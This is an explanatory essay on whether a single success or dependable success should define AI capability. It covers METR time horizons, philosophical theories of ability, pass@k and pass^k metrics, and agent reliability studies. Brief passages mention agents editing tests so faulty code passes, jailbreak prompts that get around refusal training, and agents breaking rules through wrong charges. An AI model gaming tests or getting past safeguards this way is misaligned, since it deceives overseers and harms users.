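# One success or dependable success: which standard should settle what AI systems can do

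## The dispute over one success and dependable success

People who follow AI often agree about what a system did in a test but disagree about whether it "can" do the task. Some judge by the best result anyone has obtained, others by how often the system gets that result. The choice affects forecasts of AI progress, decisions about using AI at work, and judgements about how dangerous a system is.

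A May 2026 measurement of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview set off a typical round of the dispute. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, added the model to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with a result of about sixteen hours "at 50%". This means METR estimated that the model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert sixteen hours. Some readers see a milestone, because a machine can now do two working days of skilled labour, while others see a system that fails about half the time.

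Within days, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart, since the model could solve nearly everything METR had prepared for it, and Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that the alarm was premature.

### What the figure measures

METR tests AI agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them act on a computer. David Rein, a METR researcher, describes how an agent works in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. The model receives its instructions and the current state of its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out with a tool, and then repeats the process using the result. Evaluators compare agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking each result right or wrong.

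METR's benchmark has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they vary enormously in size. Rein's example of an easy task is picking out the file that probably contains a password from a few file names, which takes a person seconds. A medium-sized task is writing twenty or thirty lines of code to process a small table of data. In one of the hardest, the agent must repair a neural network after someone has scrambled part of it. Machine-learning engineers need roughly eight hours to do this decently.

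An attempt is one independent run of an agent on one task, and METR normally makes six attempts per task. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50% or 80%. A sixteen-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks that take a skilled human sixteen hours, not how long the agent can work unsupervised. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

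Two agents with the same 50% average success rate can also differ in how dependable they are. One might solve five out of ten tasks on every attempt and never solve the other five, while the other solves each of the ten on half of its attempts. Someone who knew which five tasks the first agent could handle would be able to rely on it completely for those, but the second agent would be as likely to fail as to succeed on every task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that a benchmark's average pass rate does not reveal how the chance of success varies from task to task.

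Real agents fall between these two cases. In METR's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So "fails every second time" is a fair description of the average, but a poor one of what a user would see on most of those tasks.

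The two standards can give very different results for the same model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, did on the 19 longest tasks in METR's set, each of which METR estimated would take a human more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them (about three quarters) at least some of the time, but only four (about a fifth) reliably. Even "reliably" is imprecise when a task is attempted only a few times, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would still succeed in six out of six attempts slightly more than half the time.

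The difference between one success and dependable success causes trouble when people try to settle an argument with a signpost, an observable achievement that they agree in advance will count for or against a view about AI. One such signpost might be "An agent can do software tasks that take a person a full working day." After Opus 4.6, one side could have said this had been reached and the other could have denied it, without either getting a fact wrong.

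### The case for dependable success

Dependable success means success at a stated high rate on a stated kind of task, counting every attempt. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims made for deep learning, thinks this is what matters. He accepts for the sake of argument that METR drew its graph carefully, and he calls Mythos "awfully good at coding relative to its predecessors", but he objects to what people infer from the graph. He thinks the main problem with generative AI has been reliability, and that "a graph that demands only 50% success does not address reliable performance".

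On that basis Marcus calls Wildeford's worry about a broken chart a red herring. Mythos had exhausted METR's tasks only at the 50% success level. The same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. Marcus also points out that they are all software tasks, and suspects that the techniques behind the recent gains work best in coding and mathematics, where a program can verify the answer.

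Wildeford and Marcus are both partly right. METR warns that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with the task set it had that spring, so the chart could no longer rank the strongest models at a 50% success rate. But the same tasks can still measure those models at a stricter success rate. How much this helps is unclear because, as Marcus concedes, nobody has the figures for 95% or 99%, so researchers can infer headroom at those levels but cannot yet track it.

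Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, make a more demanding argument with their colleague Stephan Rabanser. Where Marcus wants the same measurement at a higher rate, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* (2026), say that an average success rate is not a measure of reliability at all. We call a coworker reliable, they argue, when several things are true of that person besides a good average:

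- The coworker gets the same thing right today and tomorrow.
- The work does not fall apart when conditions are a little off.
- The coworker says so when unsure.
- The mistakes, when they come, are mostly ones that somebody can fix.

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry arrived at much the same list decades ago. Aviation engineers, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a target that accounts for how severe failures are as well as how often they happen.

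They argue that reliability lags behind capability and will keep holding back deployment unless developers work on it as a separate goal. In their tests of 14 models, accuracy improved a lot and reliability only modestly. They hold agents that act without review to a strict standard, but allow what they call a discount for tools whose output a person reviews. In a creative writing assistant, they consider too much consistency a fault.

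Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge three ways they could be wrong. First, their choice of measures is partly subjective. Second, accuracy might rise so high that it no longer matters what kinds of failures remain. For unsupervised, high-stakes work, they put that point at 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. Third, progress in reliability might not be slow, even if it is slower than progress in accuracy. A straight-line projection of their own results has agents reaching full reliability in three years. They reject that projection because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, but they add that this remains to be seen.

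### The case for counting what agents can do at all

The other side often begins with a best-case demonstration, a success shown at least once, perhaps chosen from many attempts or obtained under favourable conditions. Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, mentions agents that have written a web browser, written a C compiler (a program that turns code into something a machine can run) and moved a large computer game to a new platform. Each job would take people weeks or months. The jobs were very precisely specified, and Cotra grants that the agents did not do them perfectly, but the agents still did them better than most people had expected.

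Forecasters have good reason to care about occasional successes, which show where the frontier is heading. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best agents would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours. In February, with ten months left, the estimate for Opus 4.6 came out at about 12 hours. That estimate had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra gave more weight to the 14 long tasks that the model had completed at least sometimes. Cotra concluded that agents were very unlikely to still be failing half the time at 24-hour tasks by December, and raised the forecast to more than 100 hours.

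The unstated premise is that future agents will soon do regularly what current agents do occasionally. Recent results give this some support. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the models of the day succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take people more than about four hours. Eleven months later, Opus 4.6 was reliably solving four tasks that take people more than eight hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its task set in between, and four tasks is a small sample. Still, dismissing the rare successes of 2025 as flukes would have been a poor basis for predicting the results of 2026.

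METR chose the 50% standard because 50% is the easiest success rate to estimate robustly. An agent's results are most informative on tasks it has about an even chance of completing. Near the top of the scale, agents succeed at almost every task, so a few badly built tasks can decide the result, and METR says that a 99% figure would require many more tasks than it has. This choice was about measurement and does not imply that succeeding half the time is good enough for any particular purpose, so it is not quite fair to treat METR as the standard's leading advocate, as people sometimes do.

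In a January 2026 note on the limits of the method, one of the main contributors to METR's time-horizon research wrote that a 50% horizon of several hours does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks, and that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more (METR, 2026). METR's 2025 announcement had already described the best models as capable of some tasks that take experts hours, but able to complete reliably only tasks of up to a few minutes. METR offered this as an explanation for why models beat experts on exams yet did not seem much use for automating anyone's daily work, which puzzled people at the time.

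### Three questions in one quarrel

The dispute mixes questions about the meaning of a word, about facts and about purposes. Settling one can leave the others open.

Marcus and Cotra could agree on Opus 4.6's result on every task and still disagree about whether the model can do a day's software work, because they could mean different things by "can". Running the tasks again would not resolve this. They would have to say what success rate they meant, over which tasks, and with how many tries.

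More testing helps answer the factual question of how agents perform at each success rate and how fast each figure is improving. METR has found very similar trends in the length of task that agents complete at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the true length at stricter rates to follow a similar path. Marcus replies that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether the trends will continue, and Rabanser and colleagues doubt that agents are heading for very high success rates. These views are partly compatible, because the length of task that agents complete 99.9% of the time could double as quickly as the length they complete half the time, yet remain too short for all but a few real jobs for years.

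The facts were still in dispute in late November 2026. On the 20th, METR published new measurements using much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, said that some abilities were still improving exponentially but that models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgement. When METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, they found none of the designs useful. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the result. A day later, Naam (2026) argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that agents complete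 at an 80% success rate.

People in this dispute often do not state their purpose in measuring capabilities. METR does so largely to get early warning of danger. Rein says its chief concern is a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do much of the research themselves, and a trend in 50% success may serve well as an early warning of that. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, add that they cannot rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks would transform society or allow catastrophic harm even if it succeeded only half the time. Rabanser and colleagues instead set out to explain why agents have changed the economy so gradually while doing so well on benchmarks. Knowing that an agent sometimes does well is of little use to a firm deciding whether to let it deal with customers unsupervised.

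The right standard for judging danger depends on how the system is used. An attacker who can try many times and recognise a success may need only one. But when an agent runs an industrial plant, a single failure can do the damage, so people would want to know what the agent can do with 99.9% reliability.

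## What it means to say that a system can do a task

Much of the dispute is about the meaning of "can", which philosophers have argued about for centuries, often in debates over free will. The simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, last revised 2025) is that people are able to do something if they would do it were they to try.

Ordinary failures are a problem for this theory. A good golfer who misses an easy putt has tried and failed, yet most of us would still say the golfer can sink such putts.

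A success can also be misleading evidence of ability. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities*, imagined a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Kenny held that this player lacks the ability to hit it, since the player cannot repeat the throw. He thought the same about his own spelling of "seize". He was never sure whether the word was an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guessed, and was right about half the time. On his view, he could not spell the word even when he got it right, because a correct guess is not under the guesser's control.

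Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, thinks Kenny is wrong about the single occasion. Suppose that Susie, a five-year-old, hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws and will throw at three o'clock. It is natural to say there is a 0.1% chance that she will be able to hit it then. If ability required control, the chance would have to be zero, since we know that Susie has no real control over where the dart goes. The 0.1% is also not simply the chance that she will hit it, because if there were only a 50% chance that she throws, the chance of a hit would fall to 0.05%, but the chance that she *can* hit it still seems to be 0.1%. The argument depends on intuitions about how we use words, which Mandelkern checked by informal polling.

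Judgements about AI rarely depend on who is right here, because most disputes about AI are about what philosophers call general ability, not specific ability. A trained tennis player with no racket, miles from a court, has a general ability to serve. The same player standing at the service line with racket and ball also has the specific ability to serve here and now. Mandelkern claims only that a success proves the specific ability, and he agrees with Kenny that one bullseye does not show that someone can hit bullseyes in general. If an agent has written a working C compiler, it was able to write that compiler on that occasion, but whether it can write compilers is a question about its general ability.

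### Ability as a share of situations

If a general ability requires more than one success but less than perfection, it may require succeeding often enough. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) proposes that an agent has an ability to do something if it succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to do it. Situations in which the agent does not intend to act are not counted.

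For Jaster, the proportion that matters is an agent's share of successes across possible situations, not just those that have happened. The agent's track record, its share of successes so far, is only evidence about that proportion. A benchmark result is a track record, and it is evidence of a general ability only to the extent that the benchmark's tasks resemble the tasks we care about.

The theory leaves open what counts as "sufficiently high", and Jaster thinks it should, because the threshold depends on the purpose of the conversation. Someone who has driven once or twice, badly, can truthfully answer "yes" to "can you drive?" when asked to move a car across an empty car park and "no" when asked to move it across a crowded city, without contradiction. People who disagree about what Claude Opus 4.6 can do may likewise be applying different thresholds to the same results.

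The choice of relevant situations matters just as much. In another of Jaster's examples, a child can light a firecracker with an unusually easy lighter but lacks the general ability to light firecrackers, because most lighters would be too stiff. An agent that succeeds in a carefully prepared test environment may likewise lack the general ability to do the task.

How well someone performs also counts, and we judge that in different ways. Jaster suggests that we may rank two pianists by the best performance each can give, however badly they play on other days. We may judge an emergency doctor by the worst outcomes and a fund manager by the average. So both sides of the AI dispute use standards that people already apply to one another, and Jaster's theory cannot show that either has misunderstood the word "can". But it explains why each side has to say which situations count and what share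 of successes is enough.

Some machine-learning researchers hold a similar view. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them within a fixed computing budget. Success is practically impossible when that probability is below a tiny threshold, and the model has a stable capability, as distinct from "lucky guesses", when it is above a much higher one. The tasks in between are the frontier of what the model is learning, and much of the argument over what a system "can" do is about them.

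### Why a failure may not show inability

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or has the internal capacity to do, from performance, what it does when tested. Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in linguistics. For example, a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate "swim" but has made a slip.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines, and gives two examples of how psychologists have used it. In one, babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But dropping a toy may only show poor hand control, so psychologists had babies watch a puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, which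 suggests that they did know about gravity.

In the other example, chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this could be because their vocal tracts cannot produce the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Removing the obstacle made little difference this time, so it became more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

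Someone defending an AI model can always say that it would have succeeded under better conditions, and if nobody tests this, no failure can count against the model. Psychologists avoided this problem by naming a particular obstacle, removing it and testing again. Critics of AI can also go wrong by scoring machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do, a mistake that *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns about.

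Removing the obstacles to an AI system's performance is called elicitation. It involves using prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts to draw out the best the system can do, and it can make a large difference. Models often do better when the prompt includes a few solved examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. A model that has to repair a program may fail only because it has no tool for running the program and seeing the error.

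*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against treating a single failed item as a lack of capability, since the cause may be an unstable output, an ambiguous question or software that misreads the answer. In one case, GPT-4 seemed to have become worse at a coding task after an update, but it had only changed how it formatted its code, and the marking could not handle the new format.

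Elicitation has a limit, though, because extra training changes the model, and enough of it produces a different system. If a little training brings out a skill, that is some evidence that the original model already had it, but if it takes a great deal, the new model has probably learned to do something the old one could not.

### A definition for machine-learning models

Jaster's theory is about agents with intentions, and it is unclear whether language models have any. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition that avoids the question. Roughly, a model can do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". More exactly, there must be some background conditions, such as a prompt and a way of choosing outputs, under which the model's outputs reliably succeed across examples of the task whenever they are best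 explained as directed at doing it.

Harding and Sharadin put "tried" in scare quotes because they do not assume that models have a will. Their test uses only the model's behaviour. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is really adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. Suppose instead that the prompt had begun with an instruction to answer 57 whatever the question. The answer would still be right, but changing 23 to 24 would not alter it. The model would be following the instruction, so its correct answer would not be evidence that it can add.

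To apply the definition, an evaluator runs many examples of the task under several sets of conditions and discards the outputs in which the model was not trying. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions.

The definition helps interpret refusals. Developers train models not to write hate speech, but "jailbreak" prompts, designed to get around such training, can often make them write it anyway. Harding and Sharadin argue that jailbreaks work because the training makes models try less often but doesn't make them worse at it when they do. An evaluator who sees only refusals should therefore not conclude that the model lacks the capability.

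The view that a model can do a task if it would succeed when it tried also has difficulties. If training were so effective that no prompt could ever make the model try, we would probably want to say that it had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. The simple theory of human ability has the same problem with a person whose phobia of red sweets makes it impossible for them to choose one. Harding and Sharadin suggest fixing this by requiring that some action practically available to the model would lead to success. The behavioural test also works badly for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input ought to change the output.

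For anyone interested in dependable success, the more serious problem is that Harding and Sharadin's definition discards cases where the system doesn't try. If giving up counts as not trying, an agent that gives up on half its tasks and completes the other half perfectly could do very well by this definition. A customer would still be left with half the work undone, so refusals and abandoned attempts have to count against dependable success.

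### What one result proves

We can now set out what a single success or failure proves. The argument has five steps:

1. To say that a system cannot do a task at all is to say that its chance of success is zero, whatever prompts and tools people give it.
2. A system with no chance of success never succeeds, so one genuine success refutes the claim that it cannot do the task.
3. To say that a system does a task dependably is to say that its chance of success is at least some stated rate, perhaps 90%, under stated conditions.
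4. A system with a 1% chance of success will also succeed now and then, so one success does not establish that it is dependable.
5. A system with a 90% chance of success fails one time in ten, so one failure refutes neither the claim that it can do the task nor the claim that it does so dependably. It refutes only the claim that the system never fails.

A single result can be good evidence of how often a system succeeds, though not proof. Suppose we know that a system succeeds either 90% of the time or 1% of the time, but not which. One success is 90 times as likely if the true rate is 90%, and one failure is about ten times as likely if it is 1%. These ratios assume that the system made only one attempt. If someone made a hundred attempts and published the best, even the 1% system would have had a 63% chance of producing a success. That success would still refute the claim that the system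 cannot do the task, but we would learn almost nothing from it about how often the system succeeds. A demonstration is therefore much more informative when its makers say how many attempts it took.

### What makes a success genuine

The second step of the argument depends on the word "genuine". A success is genuine if the system did not guess the answer by luck, recall it from its training data, game the test or have a human steer it to the answer.

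A system can give a correct answer by luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a perfect answer to any question, but we would say it can do hardly anything. Whether luck is a realistic explanation depends on the task. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM's chance of producing a particular 200-token passage is about one in 10 to the power of 940. A single correct answer can therefore rule out blind guessing if it is long and specific enough, but if the answers are short, the system needs to succeed repeatedly on new questions.

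Researchers testing GPT-4's causal reasoning found that it had largely memorised one of the standard test datasets, so a high score on that dataset could not show that the model was reasoning. Testing for this more general ability requires questions that the model cannot have seen. Memorised answers may still be good enough for a job in which only familiar questions come up.

A system can score well on a test without doing the task the test is meant to measure. BERT, an early language model, scored well at judging whether one statement follows from another, largely by relying on shortcuts such as checking whether the two shared many words. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples for which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. An agent that can edit files can also change the tests so that its faulty program passes.

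**Steering.** A system succeeds unassisted when it finishes a task correctly with no human stepping in along the way. Setting the task is not steering, but if a person supplies the key idea, corrects the agent halfway or tells it which of its approaches is working, the success belongs partly to that person. If a program picks the one good result out of a hundred, it is fair to count the program as part of the system, but if an expert picks it, the system has not shown that it could manage without the expert.

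### Four hard cases

Suppose someone correctly calls ten coin tosses in a row. The chance of this is one in 1,024, so if a thousand people try, there is a better than 60% chance that at least one will succeed. Mandelkern could say that this person was able to call those ten tosses. But the calls had nothing to do with how the coin would land, so the person has no general ability to call tosses, and the chance of getting the eleventh right is still one in two.

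A program that tries all 10,000 combinations on a four-digit lock will always open it, even though each guess is almost certain to be wrong. This works because the lock acts as a checker, something that distinguishes correct results from wrong ones, and because wrong guesses carry no penalty. The program can open the lock without being able to deduce the code. Its success rate is one in 10,000 if we count each guess as an attempt, and 100% if we count the whole search as one. Evaluators who allow repeated tries therefore report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The ability is also fragile. If the lock jams after three wrong guesses, the program will almost always fail, and if the code has twenty digits, a search at a billion guesses per second could take more than 3,000 years.

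A mathematician who proves one great theorem in a lifetime and fails at every other famous problem may have a success rate no better than the hopeless darts player's. But nobody produces a long, correct proof by chance, and the mathematician could explain each step and say which would fail if the assumptions changed. The success is genuine, and it doesn't need to be repeated, because other people can check the proof and use it from then on. Still, we can't infer from it whether the mathematician will solve the next problem. The same is true of an AI system that proves an open conjecture.

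Whether a surgeon who succeeds half the time can do an operation depends on the operation. If other surgeons succeed with 95% of similar patients, a hospital would be right to say that this one cannot do it. If every patient would otherwise die and no other surgeon does better, this surgeon may be one of the few people in the world who can. The success rate and the skill it measures are the same in both cases, but the harm done by failure and the alternatives are different. Someone would need to know both of these before deciding whether an agent's 50% success rate at day-long tasks is good enough.

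A best-case demonstration shows that the system can do the task in at least one set-up, on at least one attempt. Dependable success tells a user what to expect, namely that at least a given share of attempts will succeed in a particular set-up. Harding and Sharadin's definition combines the two standards, requiring reliable success but allowing the evaluator to search for the set-up that produces it. A model could therefore have a capability by their definition and still be unreliable for a customer who never finds the right prompt.

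## Measuring success over repeated attempts

Evaluators can measure both standards by running an agent on the same task several times. They use three figures:

- pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

For a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate each measure task by task and then average the results. With one attempt, all three measures are the same. As k grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level. At large k, pass@k approaches the share of tasks the agent can ever do, and pass^k approaches the share it always does.

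Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They gave Codex 164 short programming problems, each with unit tests to check whether the code did what it should. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100. On one problem, a single attempt had a 0.5% chance of passing, but 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of including at least one pass.

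A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can find the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues generated 100 attempts per problem with a further-trained version of Codex. It solved 77.5% of the problems when they used the unit tests to pick an attempt, but 44.5% when they picked the attempt the model gave the highest average probability.

The best temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, also differs between the two standards. For one small version of Codex, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100, because varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who tunes an agent to succeed at least once may therefore make it less dependable.

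### Estimating the figures from a limited number of runs

An evaluator could estimate pass@3 by making three attempts and seeing whether any succeeds, but the result would depend heavily on luck. It is better to make more attempts and reuse them. If an evaluator makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimates are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Chen and colleagues published the formula for pass@k, and *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) added pass^k and its formula.

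Suppose an agent succeeds on seven of ten attempts, and let k = 3. There are 120 possible groups of three attempts. Only one group contains no successes, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or about 99.2%. Thirty-five groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or about 29.2%.

Multiplying a measured success rate by itself to estimate pass^k gives a result that is too high on average, because it can count the same successful run more than once. For three attempts at the 70% success rate, this method gives 34.3%. The same shortcut underestimates pass@k.

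### What a score of 70% can hide

Agents with the same average score can differ in how dependable they are, and pass@k and pass^k measure the difference. Suppose three agents each score 70% on a benchmark, and we run every task eight times.

| Agent | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task on 70% of runs | 70% | 99.99% | 5.8% |
| Always solves half the tasks, never solves a tenth, and solves the rest on half of runs | 70% | 90% | 50% |
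| Always solves 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The agent in the top row will almost certainly solve any given task at least once in eight attempts, since the chance of eight failures is 0.3 to the power of eight. But its chance of solving a task eight times in a row is 0.7 to the power of eight, or less than 6%. The agent in the bottom row scores the same on both measures, however many attempts it makes.

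Two runs of each task are enough to start telling whether an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, or finds all the tasks equally hard. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that in the first case, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one does. In the second case, the chance of two successes is the square of the chance of one. An agent with a 70% score would therefore have a 70% chance of two successes in the first case and a 49% chance in the second.

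### Which of these real agents resemble

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to test customer-service agents. Their benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an online shop and an airline. One language model plays the customer, while the agent looks up records, follows company rules and changes orders or bookings. At the end, a program compares the database with the only correct outcome. Yao and colleagues argued that pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out a working answer, but that a company needs its agent to treat every customer correctly.

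GPT-4o, the best model in the 2024 tests, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing a task on all eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. If it had always solved some tasks and never the others, its pass^8 would have been 61%. GPT-4o was between these extremes. It could do some tasks dependably, but there were many it could not.

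The notations pass@k and pass^k are easy to mix up. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives the τ-bench result as 61% pass@1 and 25% pass@8. This is impossible, because extra attempts cannot lower the chance of at least one success.

More recent data are closer to all-or-nothing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time. They would have expected about 60% if each run were independent and its chance of success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a person. So tasks that take people equally long must differ a good deal in how hard they are for a particular model.

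The 83% includes unanimous failures as well as unanimous successes, so it is not the share of tasks on which agents are dependable. Some of the unanimous successes will come from tasks that the model usually but not always solves. Runs can also agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shared server fault.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, separates the successes from the failures. Lee used results from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in everyday and professional software, which 22 models attempted three times each. For each pairing of a model with a task, the results were:

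| Result over three attempts | Share of pairings |
|---|---|
| Success every time | 12.5% |
| Failure every time | 65.0% |
| Mixed | 22.5% |

In 77.5% of the model-task pairings, all three attempts had the same result, usually failure. Only about 36% of the pairings with at least one success had three successes, so one success was poor evidence that these models would succeed at the same task again.

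Lee also compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. In successful runs, the model kept closer to the set of tools that other models used when they succeeded. This difference became detectable between halfway and three quarters of the way through a run. After one unusual choice of tool, the next choice was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. Lee concludes that small random departures build up until the run fails. But models may instead try unusual tools because the run is already going wrong, and a difference that appears late fits either explanation.

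Training can make occasional successes more regular. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. On about 500 business tasks in five areas, single-attempt success rose by between 4 and 14.5 percentage points, depending on the area. But with 20 attempts per task, the two versions did almost equally well. The training seems to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do sometimes, without adding many new ones. This result comes from only one model, but it supports the forecasters' view that occasional success today can become regular success later.

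### When a user can learn which tasks an agent handles

Suppose a firm has the same fifty kinds of job every month and tries an agent on each several times. If the agent always does 35 of them well and always fails at the others, the firm can give the agent those 35 and keep the rest. If the agent instead does each job well 70% of the time, somebody has to check every result.

Because a high share of results are unanimous, this kind of learning is often worthwhile, but it has to be done separately for each agent. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis with three kinds of task, Claude Sonnet 5 was steady on one kind and unreliable on another, while GLM-5.3-Flash showed the reverse. On one kind of task, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task either on all three attempts or on none. On another kind, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task on all three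 attempts.

An AI system may also become less dependable at a job when that job is part of a larger one. Zhao tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. When the whole task was 24 steps long, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in 573 of 800. Most of the drop seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A firm that has seen an agent do a small job dependably should test it again before making that job part of a bigger one.

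### The Princeton reliability study

Repeated runs test whether an AI agent gets the same thing right each time, which is only one of the four qualities of a reliable coworker described earlier. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured all four in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The final version covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

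The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. From τ-bench they took 26 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. They ran every task five times under normal conditions, then reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data. After each agent finished, they asked how confident it was, and they used a language model to check for broken rules.

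From these tests they calculated twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Choice of actions | Whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and number of calls stay similar |
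| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much it keeps when data formats and tools change |
| | Prompt | How much it keeps when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether, for example, it is right 80% of the time when 80% confident |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
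| | Brier score | How close its stated confidence is to what happens, overall |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which it breaks no rules |
| | Harm severity | How mild the harm is when it does break one |

Each task's outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would still have a good average.

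The team's main finding, that reliability lags behind accuracy, still holds for the newer models. Over two years of releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. In the latest results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across agents, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

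Some kinds of reliability improved more than others. Recent models are much better calibrated and break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Most agents handle failing tools and changed formats well, but many still do worse when someone rewords the instructions. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

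Discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to correct results than to wrong ones, has not improved on GAIA, and some of the newest models are worse at it. This matters to anyone who wants to check only the doubtful results. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which results to check.

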